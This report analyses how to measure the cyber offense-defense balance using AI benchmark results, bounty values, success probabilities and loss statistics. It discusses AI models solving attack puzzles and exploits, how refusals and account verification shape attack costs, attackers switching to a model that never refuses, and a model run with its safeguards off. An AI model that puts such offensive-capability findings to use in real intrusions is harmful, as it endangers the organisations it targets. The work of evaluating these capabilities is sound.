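Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tried to measure attack and defense on the same scale by comparing how much AI models achieve for a given amount of money. For attack, they used 39 capture-the-flag puzzles from Cybench. For defense, they used 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a contest in which players search a fictional company's security logs to work out how intruders defaced its website and infected its systems with ransomware. Each model tried every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per try. The costs include model fees and paid lookups, such as the ownership history of a web address, but not servers or human analysts' time.

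GPT-5.5 did best on the attack test, solving 94.1% of the puzzles at a reported $1.16 per solve. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4% at $1.45. On the defense test, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points at $2.98 per thousand points.

The reported cost per solved puzzle divides the total cost of all three tries by the average number of puzzles solved in one try. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 110 of its 117 tries for $42.47, which is $0.39 per success rather than the reported $1.16. Correcting this doesn't change the ranking much, since nearly every model had three tries, but a comparison of the $1.16 with a figure from another study would be off by a factor of three.

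Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra money helps attack more than defense. To test this, they replayed each finished run and counted a task as failed once its cost passed $0.80. These are the scores with that limit and without it:

| Model | Attack | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

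Their explanation is plausible. More money lets an attacking model recover from false starts, while a defending model that has missed the important clue tends to spend it on more searches in the wrong place. The best evidence for this is DeepSeek v4 Flash's result on the defense test. Doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points, although it made about 500 more tool calls.

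The results for the other two models are less convincing, because each had little room to improve on one of the tests. GPT-5.5 gained more points on defense than on attack, but the extra money removed 29% of its failures on attack and 27% on defense. For Claude Opus 4.8, it removed 42% on attack and 30% on defense. So the difference between attack and defense is large for one of the three models.

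The defense scores also partly reflect memory. The contest has been public for years, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points without seeing any logs. A shared unit isn't enough here either, because the models solved puzzles rather than breaking into companies, and answered questions about old intrusions rather than stopping new ones. The study can show which model is more cost-effective for each task, but not whether a dollar buys more in attack or in defense.

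### The model that looked cheapest

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved puzzle in the study, $0.42, and refused 90.6% of its attempts. A refusal costs almost nothing because the model stops before doing any work. Sol spent a total of $1.55 and succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse. Claude Fable 5 spent $1.64 and refused all 117 attempts, so it has no cost per success.

An attacker couldn't buy the other solutions at Sol's price, because repeated attempts aren't independent and asking again about a refused puzzle would probably lead to another refusal. Sol did have the skill to solve more of the puzzles. After the researchers' account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks, a new run solved 87.2% of them. Sol's defense score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs.

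Safeguards add to a real attacker's costs, because getting around them takes work or a verified account. The attacker can also switch to another model, such as DeepSeek v4 Flash, which never refused. A scorecard should therefore use the cheapest available attack, as cryptographers do, and report the success rate next to the cost.

The lowest cost per success may apply only to easy targets. With the $0.80 limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded 89 times at an average cost of $0.34. With the full budget, it succeeded 12 more times at about $1.54 each. An average over all 101 successes would hide that the harder puzzles cost several times as much.

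### Dollars spent, dollars of bounty and dollars of damage

A benchmark can also assign a monetary value to a flaw. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 flaws from 25 real software projects. Organizations had paid bug bounties for these flaws, rewarding people who reported or fixed them. AI agents had three kinds of task: Detect (find a flaw and prove it with a working exploit), Exploit (attack a flaw that the researchers describe) and Patch (fix a flaw). Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

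These are the results for the best agent at Detect and the best at Exploit. The costs for Codex CLI are estimates:

| Agent | Task | Successes out of 40 | AI cost | Cost per success | Value of bounties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | Detect | 5 | $123 | $25 | $3,720 |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | Exploit | 19 | $34 | $1.77 | Not assigned |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | Patch | 36 | $45 | $1.24 | $14,152 |
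| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | Detect | 2 | $203 | $101 | $1,025 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | Exploit | 27 | $63 | $2.34 | Not assigned |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | Patch | 24 | $66 | $2.76 | $11,285 |

The models are old, but the design has an advantage over Kassianik and colleagues' because attack and defense involve the same flaws. Patching was cheaper than exploiting for one agent and more expensive for the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI did well at patching because its code-editing tools are more useful for repairs than for attacks.

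A bounty is indirect evidence of what it costs to find a flaw. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, proposed that software companies use rewards to find out how hard their products are to break. If a company offers $5,000 and someone soon reports a flaw, finding one probably costs less than $5,000. If nobody claims the reward for years, finding a flaw may cost more, or perhaps nobody is looking. AI can make old bounties a poor guide to current costs.

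Bounty amounts also depend on rules that have little to do with harm. One program that paid for three of the flaws gives 80% of each award for the discovery and 20% for the repair. Across the benchmark, repairs earned about a quarter as much as discoveries on average, even though repairs are what protect users.

Adding up bounties can count the same flaw several times. Zhang and colleagues report that their eight agents completed $69,508 worth of Patch tasks, but this total counts a flaw's bounty once for every agent that fixed it. Counting each flaw once gives $14,793.50.

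None of the benchmark's dollar figures measure damage. Exploit tasks have no assigned value, and Zhang and colleagues say the harm from attacks is harder to quantify. One of the flaws let a user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete other organizations' projects. The damage would depend on what was in the projects and whether anyone had a copy, but neither affects the cost of the attack or the size of the bounty.

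### What defenders pay

The offense-defense balance compares the attacker's costs with the defender's, so cost per successful attack needs a counterpart. The obvious one is cost per attack prevented. If a defense costs *D* a year and lowers the success rate of *N* attempts from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>, this is

*D* / (*N* × (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)).

Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year for monitoring that cuts attackers' success rate from 50% to 10%. If it faces 10 attempts a year, the monitoring prevents four successful attacks at $12,500 each. If it faces 1,000 attempts, the monitoring prevents 400 at $125 each. The cost per attack prevented is a hundred times lower, but the company now suffers 100 successful attacks a year instead of one. This measure is therefore a bad indicator of who is winning, because it improves when attackers become more active.

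Missile defense planners avoided this problem by using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of an additional defense divided by what the attacker must pay to cancel its effect. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the Reagan administration, set three conditions for deploying missile defenses, which Arms Control Wonk (2010) lists as feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition means that an extra unit of defense must cost less than the extra offense needed to overcome it. If it costs more, the attacker can cancel every improvement for less than the defender spent on it, so further spending on defense leaves the defender worse off relative to the attacker.

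Suppose each attempt in the monitoring example costs the attackers $200. Their cost per success rises from $400 to $2,000, so they need five times as many attempts to succeed as often as before. If they used to make 10 attempts a year, the extra 40 cost $8,000, and the $50,000 defense fails Nitze's test. If they used to make 1,000, the extra 4,000 cost $800,000, and the defense passes. This assumes that monitoring costs the same however many attacks there are. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* disputes this, because staff have to review every alert and investigate every incident.

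Software also lets defenders share costs in a way that missile defense doesn't, because a company can write a patch once and protect every customer who installs it. Longer cryptographic keys favor the defender even more, since they can multiply an attacker's work by millions while adding modestly to the defender's. Doubling HAWK's keys would restore its original strength and pass Nitze's test by an enormous margin, but that test doesn't compare one defense with another. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* observes that efficiency was the scheme's entire purpose, so the larger version would be hard to justify when there are alternatives.

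Cost-exchange ratios are also difficult to estimate, even for missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quotes a Soviet source claiming that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as Reagan's planned defenses, a ratio of between 50 to 1 and 100 to 1 against the defender. Heritage thought countermeasures would cost much more, and added that costs "do not stand still." Both sides were estimating the price of weapons nobody had built. Attack costs in computer security are easier to test, but they may change within months.

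The cost-exchange ratio can also stay constant while the danger grows, because AI lowers defenders' costs as well as attackers'. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the latest models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. If AI made both attack and defense ten times cheaper, the ratio would not change. But a break-in that used to cost $20,000 and earn $10,000 would cost $2,000 and become worth attempting.

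### When skilled attackers are scarce

Trailing-edge organizations that bet that nobody would bother to attack them were relying on what Irregular calls attacker scarcity, the assumption that few attackers have the expertise and time for sophisticated attacks. Irregular gives the example of a software company with 50 employees. Even if its defenses are weak, it has little to fear from expert hackers, because they have more valuable targets. Irregular, too, expects AI to weaken this protection.

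The argument depends on opportunity cost, which an attacker's accounts wouldn't show. Suppose an expert can carry out only ten attacks a year and there are plenty of targets worth $500,000 each. Attacking the small company for $20,000 would mean giving up one of those targets, so the attack would really cost $500,000, however little the expert spends on servers. An AI system that runs many attacks at once doesn't face this choice, so the small company could lose its protection even if the recorded expenses of an attack stayed the same.

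Some evidence suggests that expertise is becoming less scarce. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. The engineers had an unreleased model and colleagues who knew how to use it, so the result shows that this is possible, but not that ordinary criminals can do it. Irregular's own example is a test in which models learned to forge signatures by breaking an unusual cryptographic scheme. Irregular gives no figures for how many more organizations are facing expert attacks.

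Making one step much cheaper may reduce the cost of the whole attack far less. If writing an exploit accounts for $6,000 of a $10,000 attack and AI makes that step a hundred times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of about 2.5, to $4,060. The remaining costs might include hiding from the police, negotiating a ransom and laundering the money. Irregular is right that AI can change the economics of an attack without automating all of it, but the steps that still need people limit how far the cost can fall and how many attacks a group can carry out.

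The number of attackers also matters, apart from what each one pays. Greenstadt and colleagues distinguish a product's security strength, which they measure by the expected cost of finding a flaw, from the risk of using the product, which also depends on the number of potential attackers. If a method costs $4,000 per success and the number of attackers using it grows from ten to ten thousand, the cost per successful attack is still $4,000, but there could be a thousand times as many victims.

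## Attacker success probability as a common unit

People who run a hospital or a bank usually care more about how likely a break-in is than about what it costs the intruder. Attacker success probability measures this likelihood. Like Van Evera's probability of conquest, it can measure the offense-defense balance, and most indicators in a scorecard should affect it.

### The conditions behind the number

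A success probability is the chance that a particular attacker reaches a particular goal against a particular target, with a given effort and within a given period. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs against the Zero Energy network suggest a probability near 100%, but only under these conditions:

| Condition | In the Zero Energy test |
|---|---|
| Attacker | GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off |
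| Goal | Control of the research department's Windows systems |
| Target | One simulated network that nobody was monitoring |
| Effort | One run, at a median cost of $168 |
| Period | A median of 15.4 hours |

A change in any row can affect the probability. For example, a security team watching the network would lower it, and an easier goal, such as reading one employee's email, would raise it.

### Attempts, campaigns and years

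The period and the effort cause the most confusion, because people quote chances per attempt, per campaign and per year as if they were the same thing. A campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker on one target. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a campaign of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If better defenses halve the chance per attempt to 0.5% but AI lets the attacker make 400 attempts, the campaign's chance of success rises to 87%. Defense has then improved when measured per attempt but worsened when measured per campaign.

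The formula also holds only if attempts are independent. If an attacker has a list of 100 passwords and exactly one works, a password picked at random has a 1% chance, but trying the whole list is certain to succeed. If instead 1% of companies have a flaw that the attacker's only tool can exploit, one attempt on a random company has a 1% chance, and so do 100 attempts on that same company. A 1% chance per attempt is therefore compatible with a 1% or 100% chance per campaign, as well as the 63% that the formula gives for 100 independent attempts.

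AI evaluators publish success rates for both single attempts and campaigns of repeated attempts. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and averaged a 59% success rate on another set of tests, CyScenarioBench. The first result is closer to a campaign figure and the second to a chance per attempt, so readers can't tell from these figures which set was easier for the model.

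The chance per year also depends on how many attackers try. A company that faces five independent campaigns a year, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 41% chance of at least one break-in. Rick Howard's definition of winning uses a yearly figure like this. It is the most useful figure for the organization, but it mixes the strength of defenses with the number of attacks. When the chances are small, the yearly chance is roughly the number of attempts times the chance per attempt. Healey and Jain cite a 3.7-fold rise in a typical firm's risk of an incident. That rise could have occurred even if defenses had halved the chance per attempt, provided that attempts rose about 7.4-fold.

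### From effort to probability

Economists use contest success functions to describe how the effort of two rivals determines each one's chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, mention tournaments, conflict and sports among the uses. The best-known version is the Tullock function, which *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) considers well suited to cybersecurity investment. If the attacker invests *x* and the defender *y*, the attacker's chance is

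*x* / (*x* + *y*).

An attacker who spends $1 million against a defender's $3 million has a 25% chance of success. A second million raises it to 40% and a third to 50%, so each million adds less than the one before.

In the Tullock function only the ratio of the investments matters, so nothing changes if both sides double their spending. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, contrasts such functions with ones that use the difference, where the chance follows a logistic curve:

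1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (*x* − *y*))).

If the attacker spends $2 million and the defender spends $1 million, the ratio form gives the attacker a 67% chance of success, which stays the same when both sides double their spending. The difference form, with *k* = 1 per million dollars, gives 73% before the doubling and 88% after. Whether an arms race favors the attacker can therefore depend on which formula the analyst picks.

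A more elaborate function comes from Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, which models AI on both sides. Without AI, an attack succeeds with probability *q*<sub>0</sub>. Writing *h* for the factor by which AI strengthens the attack and *m* for the effect of the defender's AI, the chance becomes

*q*<sub>0</sub>*h* / (*q*<sub>0</sub>*h* + (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)(1 + *m*)).

Suppose *q*<sub>0</sub> is 20%. A defender whose AI has an effect of *m* = 3 cuts the chance to 5.9%. If the attacker then uses AI to double the strength of the attack, the chance rises to 11.1%. But Bono assumes that attackers also use AI to find ways around the defender's AI. If this halves *m* to 1.5, the chance rises to 16.7%, close to the original 20%. The more defensive AI there is, the more the attacker gains by weakening it, so one unit of attack doesn't offset a fixed amount of defense. The paper doesn't estimate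 these quantities from data, so it can explain why an exchange rate would shift but can't supply one.

### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens to the balance as both sides invest more. Their model of zero-days assumes that a system has *N* flaws, that attacker and defender search for them separately, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. A flaw becomes a zero-day if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't. If the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, neither greater than *N*, the expected number of zero-days is

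*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

The attacker finds *A* flaws, and the probability that the defender missed any given one is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. The table applies this formula to a system with 10 flaws. It also gives the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day, assuming each side finds exactly as many flaws as its effort implies.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one | Effort the attacker would need to expect one |
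|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 2 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | Impossible |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because the two rarely find the same flaws. Past the halfway point, more searching helps the defender, who has found so many flaws that the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole front.

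The third column shows a weakness of probability as a unit. Between five flaws and nine, the expected number of zero-days falls by nearly two thirds, but the chance of having at least one only falls from 99.6% to 90%. If an attacker needs only one way in, the defender's progress barely lowers the attacker's chance of success until the search is almost complete.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient for this pattern:

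- Full coverage of any one point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it gets through at one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 10% chance of missing, then on average 10 missiles produce one hit and 1,000 produce 100. More interceptors would not solve this, partly because they would start to interfere with one another. Growth on both sides therefore favors offense at every scale.

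It is uncertain whether software meets the second condition. The model assumes that developers add no new flaws during the search, and that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyzes a defender who discovers attacks at random, with possible repeats. If each repair stops one attack, stopping all *N* takes an expected *N* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*) discoveries. For 1,000 possible attacks, this is about 7,500 discoveries, compared with 1,000 if none repeated. But a repair often stops a family of similar attacks. If the 1,000 attacks fall into 100 families of equal size, about 520 discoveries are enough. So the defender's prospects depend heavily on whether developers fix single bugs or the mistakes that produce them.

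Overlap between the two searches matters just as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that attackers and defenders using highly optimized tools may find more of the same flaws than people working in their own ways, which would favor the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides find the flaws in the same order with equal effort, the attacker never gets a zero-day. They therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defense to win if tools let defenders find most of the flaws in their software faster than developers introduce new ones.

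### Two readings of one curve

Cost and probability, as units for a scorecard, describe the same relationship between investment and attack success. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a metric for each. Ratio-for-success is the ratio of investments at which an attack reaches a given level of success, and it generalizes Glaser and Kaufmann's definition of the offense-defense balance. Success-from-a-ratio is the level of success an attack reaches at a given ratio of investments, and it generalizes Van Evera's definition.

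An invented example shows both readings. The table gives an attacker's chance of breaking into a certain company with different budgets:

| Attacker's budget | Chance in year 1 | Chance in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | 20% |
| $10,000 | 20% | 40% |
| $100,000 | 60% | 50% |
| $1,000,000 | 90% | 60% |

Each row shows how the attacker's probability of success has changed at a fixed cost. With $1,000, it has risen from 5% to 20%, and with $1 million, it has fallen from 90% to 60%. Finding the same probability in both columns shows how the cost of reaching it has changed. A 20% chance now costs a tenth as much, and a 60% chance costs ten times as much.

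The two curves cross somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000. AI may have made simple attacks more effective while the company's new monitoring catches elaborate ones. Summarizing this change in a single number requires an assumption about who attacks. If 95% of attackers have $1,000 and the rest have $1 million, the average chance of success rises from 9% to 22%. If half have each budget, it falls from 48% to 40%. Measuring cost instead of probability still requires a choice about which probability to hold fixed.

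### When an attack stops paying

For criminals who want money, one point on the curve matters more than the rest. Suppose an attack costs *c*, a successful one earns *b*, and the defense blocks a share *d* of attacks. The attacker's average profit is

*b* × (1 − *d*) − *c*.

The profit is negative when *b* × (1 − *d*) is less than *c*. Dividing by *b* and rearranging gives the break-even condition that Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, derive for AI-assisted attacks:

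*d* > 1 − *c*/*b*.

If a successful attack earns $10,000 and each attempt costs $100, attacks stop being profitable once the defense blocks more than 99% of them. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the defense has to block more than 99.9%. This is an increase of only 0.9 percentage points, but it means letting through fewer than one attack in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. If every attack would succeed without multi-factor authentication, the 99.22% reduction in risk that Microsoft's researchers estimated for it would be enough to make attacks unprofitable at $100 each, but not at $10.

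A small improvement in blocking can deter attackers when a larger one does not. If each attack costs $100, raising the block rate from 98% to 98.9% nearly halves each attacker's successes but gives none of them a reason to stop. Raising it further to 99.1% makes the attack unprofitable.

The threshold is less sharp in practice because attackers don't know the blocking rate exactly, their costs differ, and a government that wants military secrets may not put a price on them. The condition also applies only to targets that have the defense, and attacking other companies may still be very profitable.

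### A competition between AI attackers and defenders

Tests in which attackers face live defenders come closest to measuring success probability directly. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking competitions. In each match, two teams had identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each team used one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents had full control of their own machines, while the attacking agents got only the opponent's network address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services stopped working.

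| What counts as a success | Teams that succeeded | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% |
| Defense: fixing at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% |
| Defense: also keeping services fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% |
| Defense: also keeping the opponent out | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% |

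Under the most lenient definition of defense, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.019). When defenders had to keep services running, they succeeded slightly less often than attackers. This requirement is reasonable because a hospital can't protect its patients by switching off its records system. The defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

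The data is too sparse to show an equilibrium, although Mayoral-Vilches, one of the researchers, later called the result "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway". Attackers led defenders who kept services running by 4.3 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from 13.6 points in the defenders' favor to 22.3 points in the attackers'. A test with 46 results can easily miss a large difference. The test also used an old model that sometimes needed human help, and the time limit probably hurt the attackers most, since only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine.

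A bigger problem is that a failed attack doesn't always count as a successful defense. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, and seven others met the strictest definition of defense. The remaining 26 weren't broken into, but their defenders either fixed nothing or failed to keep services fully available. For a scorecard, the attacker success probability in this test is 28.3%, whatever the definition of defense. To learn what the defending agents contributed, the researchers would have to repeat the matches without them. Mayoral-Vilches cites later tests of AI agents that defend systems in real time, in which attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup.

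Results from newer models are mixed on whether AI is better at attack or defense. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 209 publicly disclosed flaws to exploit and to repair. An attack counted if it reproduced the signs of the flaw, such as a crash, and a repair counted if it suppressed them. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 and 120. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at more repairs than attacks, 175 to 161, although that difference could be due to chance. It made three fewer repairs than GPT-5.5, so it leans more toward defense than GPT-5.5 only because it was much worse at attacking.

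Heldt and colleagues also tested agents in five software environments with no public solutions. They found higher scores for repair in two environments and for attack in three, but warn that the two scores use different criteria, so a higher score doesn't prove greater ability.

The definition of a successful repair matters at least as much here as in the competition. In 92 of 524 tests where the original exploit no longer worked on the defended software, another exploit did. When attackers could read the defender's changes and respond, they won 115 of 117 rounds, but an attacker also won if the repair broke the program, and the rounds came from continuing sessions rather than separate trials. *PatchBench* (2026) compared 11 agents on 213 repair tasks and found that counting every patch that stops the original exploit as correct inflates the number of correct patches by a factor of 1.83.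 Counting this way can also reverse a ranking. One agent stopped 96.2% of the original exploits and solved 42.3% of the tasks when using GPT-5, but stopped 77.9% and solved 44.1% when using Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### When attackers choose their targets

Real attackers choose their targets, while test participants are assigned theirs by researchers, so real attackers' observed success rate isn't the chance that a random attack would work. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) raise this objection to a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security had used. The formula defines risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds "given that it occurs", times its consequences. They argue that the probability of success is undefined until someone specifies how the attacker decides when to attack.

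Suppose an attacker's chance of breaking into a company varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An attacker who strikes on random days succeeds half the time. One who waits for a chance of at least 50% succeeds 75% of the time, and one who waits for at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time. The company's defenses are the same in all three cases, so a rising success rate may mean only that attackers have become more patient.

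Research by the attacker has a similar effect. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance, who can carry out only one:

| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Chance of an attack | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% |
| Whether B will work | 100% | 72% |
| Whether each plan will work | 72% | 100% |

In the middle row, the attacker uses B when it will work and otherwise tries A, so the probability of success is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%. In the last row, the attacker gives up if neither plan will work, so the observed success rate rises to 100%. Yet the defender is in one sense slightly safer than in the middle row, because there are fewer attacks and the chance of a successful attack is the same.

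*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, from the US National Research Council, likewise concludes that event trees, which assign a probability to each step of an attack, are not enough on their own to model intelligent adversaries.

Ezell, one of the formula's defenders, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would work for real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right on both points, but the examples don't show how large the error usually is. If attackers can learn little in advance, the simple calculation may be good enough. Brown and Cox give a case in which the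 attacker's research is too weak to change the choice of plan.

For some purposes, the probability should reflect attackers' choices. An organization that wants to know its chance of a break-in this year should count all the attacks it will face, including those it attracts by looking weak. But that probability is a poor measure of how strong defenses are. Bono conjectures that much private spending on defense only redirects attacks to other companies. If so, a lower risk for one company is little evidence of a lower total risk.

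Tests with assigned targets can separate the strength of defenses from attackers' choice of targets. Researchers could attack the same representative sample of organizations every year, with permission and a fixed budget, and report the share they break into. These tests wouldn't show how real attackers choose targets. When the attacker's knowledge is unknown, Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of plausible probabilities and picking the defense whose worst result within that range is least bad. In the earlier example, where adoption and exploit scores rose and the defense was perfect, the chance of success halved for attacks on random targets but doubled for attackers who could see which systems were unprotected, so a defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect needs both figures.

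## Reported losses and expected loss

The probability that an attack succeeds doesn't measure how much harm it would do. A 10% chance of a break-in matters far more to a hospital that would lose its patient records than to a shop that would lose a day's sales. Money lost is a closer measure of harm, and it can be given as reported loss or expected loss. Reported loss is what victims say they lost in some past period. Expected loss is the average loss to anticipate, given the number of attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. A house with a 1% yearly chance of a fire that would cost $300,000 has an expected loss of $3,000 a year. Its reported loss is zero in most years and $300,000 in the year of a fire.

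### What victims report

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In 2024, losses rose from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion while the number of complaints fell, as Healey and Jain pointed out. Total losses are the number of complaints times the average loss, so the average loss rose that year. In 2025, both losses and complaints rose, with more than one million complaints and an average loss of $20,699.

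Both series depend on which victims file complaints. CyberScoop notes that the FBI's figures cover only reported incidents and that an unknown number of victims never report. Suppose people lose $100 billion every year and report 15% of it. If a publicity campaign raises that share to 20%, reported losses grow by a third, from $15 billion to $20 billion, even though actual losses have not changed. Better reporting could therefore explain much of a 26% rise in one year, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a fivefold rise in five years.

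The gap is especially large for ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with total losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each. The FBI says the total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. Some victims don't report a loss amount, and the total also excludes cases that victims report directly to a local FBI office.

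The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total reported losses. These figures are a poor measure of how much AI contributes to crime, because a victim often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a convincing message.

### Ransoms paid and damage done

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, measures ransomware by how much money criminals receive. By this measure, ransomware revenue fell 35% in 2024, while the number of victims stayed near its record. Chainalysis put 2025 revenue at about $820 million, while the number of attacks claimed by gangs grew by 50%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

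These figures change after publication. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million as it identified more payments. If the 2023 total has stayed the same, the 35% fall shrinks to about 29%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to grow in the same way, to about $900 million. Comparing the first 2025 figure with the revised 2024 figure shows a fall of 8%, but comparing the two first figures, or the two revised figures, shows a rise of about 1%.

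Ransomware revenue can stay almost constant while the number and size of payments change greatly. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that 63.8% of victims paid in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, while the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000. If those shares apply to the attacks that gangs claimed, the number of payments fell by about a third, so with revenue almost constant, the average payment must have grown by about half.

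A falling payment rate supports Healey and Jain's propositions about criminal finances. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because a company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems and loses sales in the meantime. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, according to The Record. That is about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis had traced for the year.

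### What a typical incident costs

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) finds that the median loss from a security incident rose about fifteenfold between 2008 and 2024, from $190,000 to almost $3 million. Other sources give very different figures. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses about 70,000 US insurance claims, about 38,000 of which led to a payment, and finds a median loss of $83,000. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million.

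| Source | Loss per incident | Incidents covered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Median of $83,000 | Paid claims by insured US organizations, 2019–2025 | Up about 80% from 2019 to 2024 |
| Cyentia Institute | Median of almost $3 million | Publicly known incidents | Up about fifteenfold since 2008 |
| IBM | Mean of $4.99 million | Data breaches worldwide | Up 12% in a year |

The two medians differ by a factor of about 36, probably in large part because they are based on different incidents. Cyentia's data comes from breach disclosures, company filings and lawsuits, where small incidents are less likely to appear. Verizon's data includes many small businesses. Its median is $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million and about $283,000 for those above $250 million.

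Verizon calls its loss amounts a floor because insurance doesn't cover every kind of harm. But it also leaves out claims on which insurers paid nothing because the loss was smaller than the deductible. Including those would probably lower the median.

The trends are more similar than the levels. A fifteenfold rise over sixteen years is about 18% a year, and Verizon's 80% rise over five years is about 12% a year. US consumer prices rose by only about 23% over those five years, so inflation alone doesn't explain Verizon's increase.

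Reported losses may have grown partly because companies have more to lose. A business that takes all its orders online loses more from a day's outage than one that takes half of them by phone, even if both are equally easy to break into. Dividing losses by revenue corrects for part of this, since larger companies have more to lose, and the Cyentia Institute still finds an eightfold increase after doing so. But revenue doesn't reflect how much of a company's business depends on computers, so losses as a share of revenue can still rise without any gain in attackers' ability.

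Incident counts also depend on whether and when incidents are disclosed. Cyentia attributes part of the early growth in its quarterly count to new laws that made companies disclose breaches. The count appears to drop at the end of 2024 only because many of the latest incidents had not yet become public.

### Heavy tails and the Binance theft

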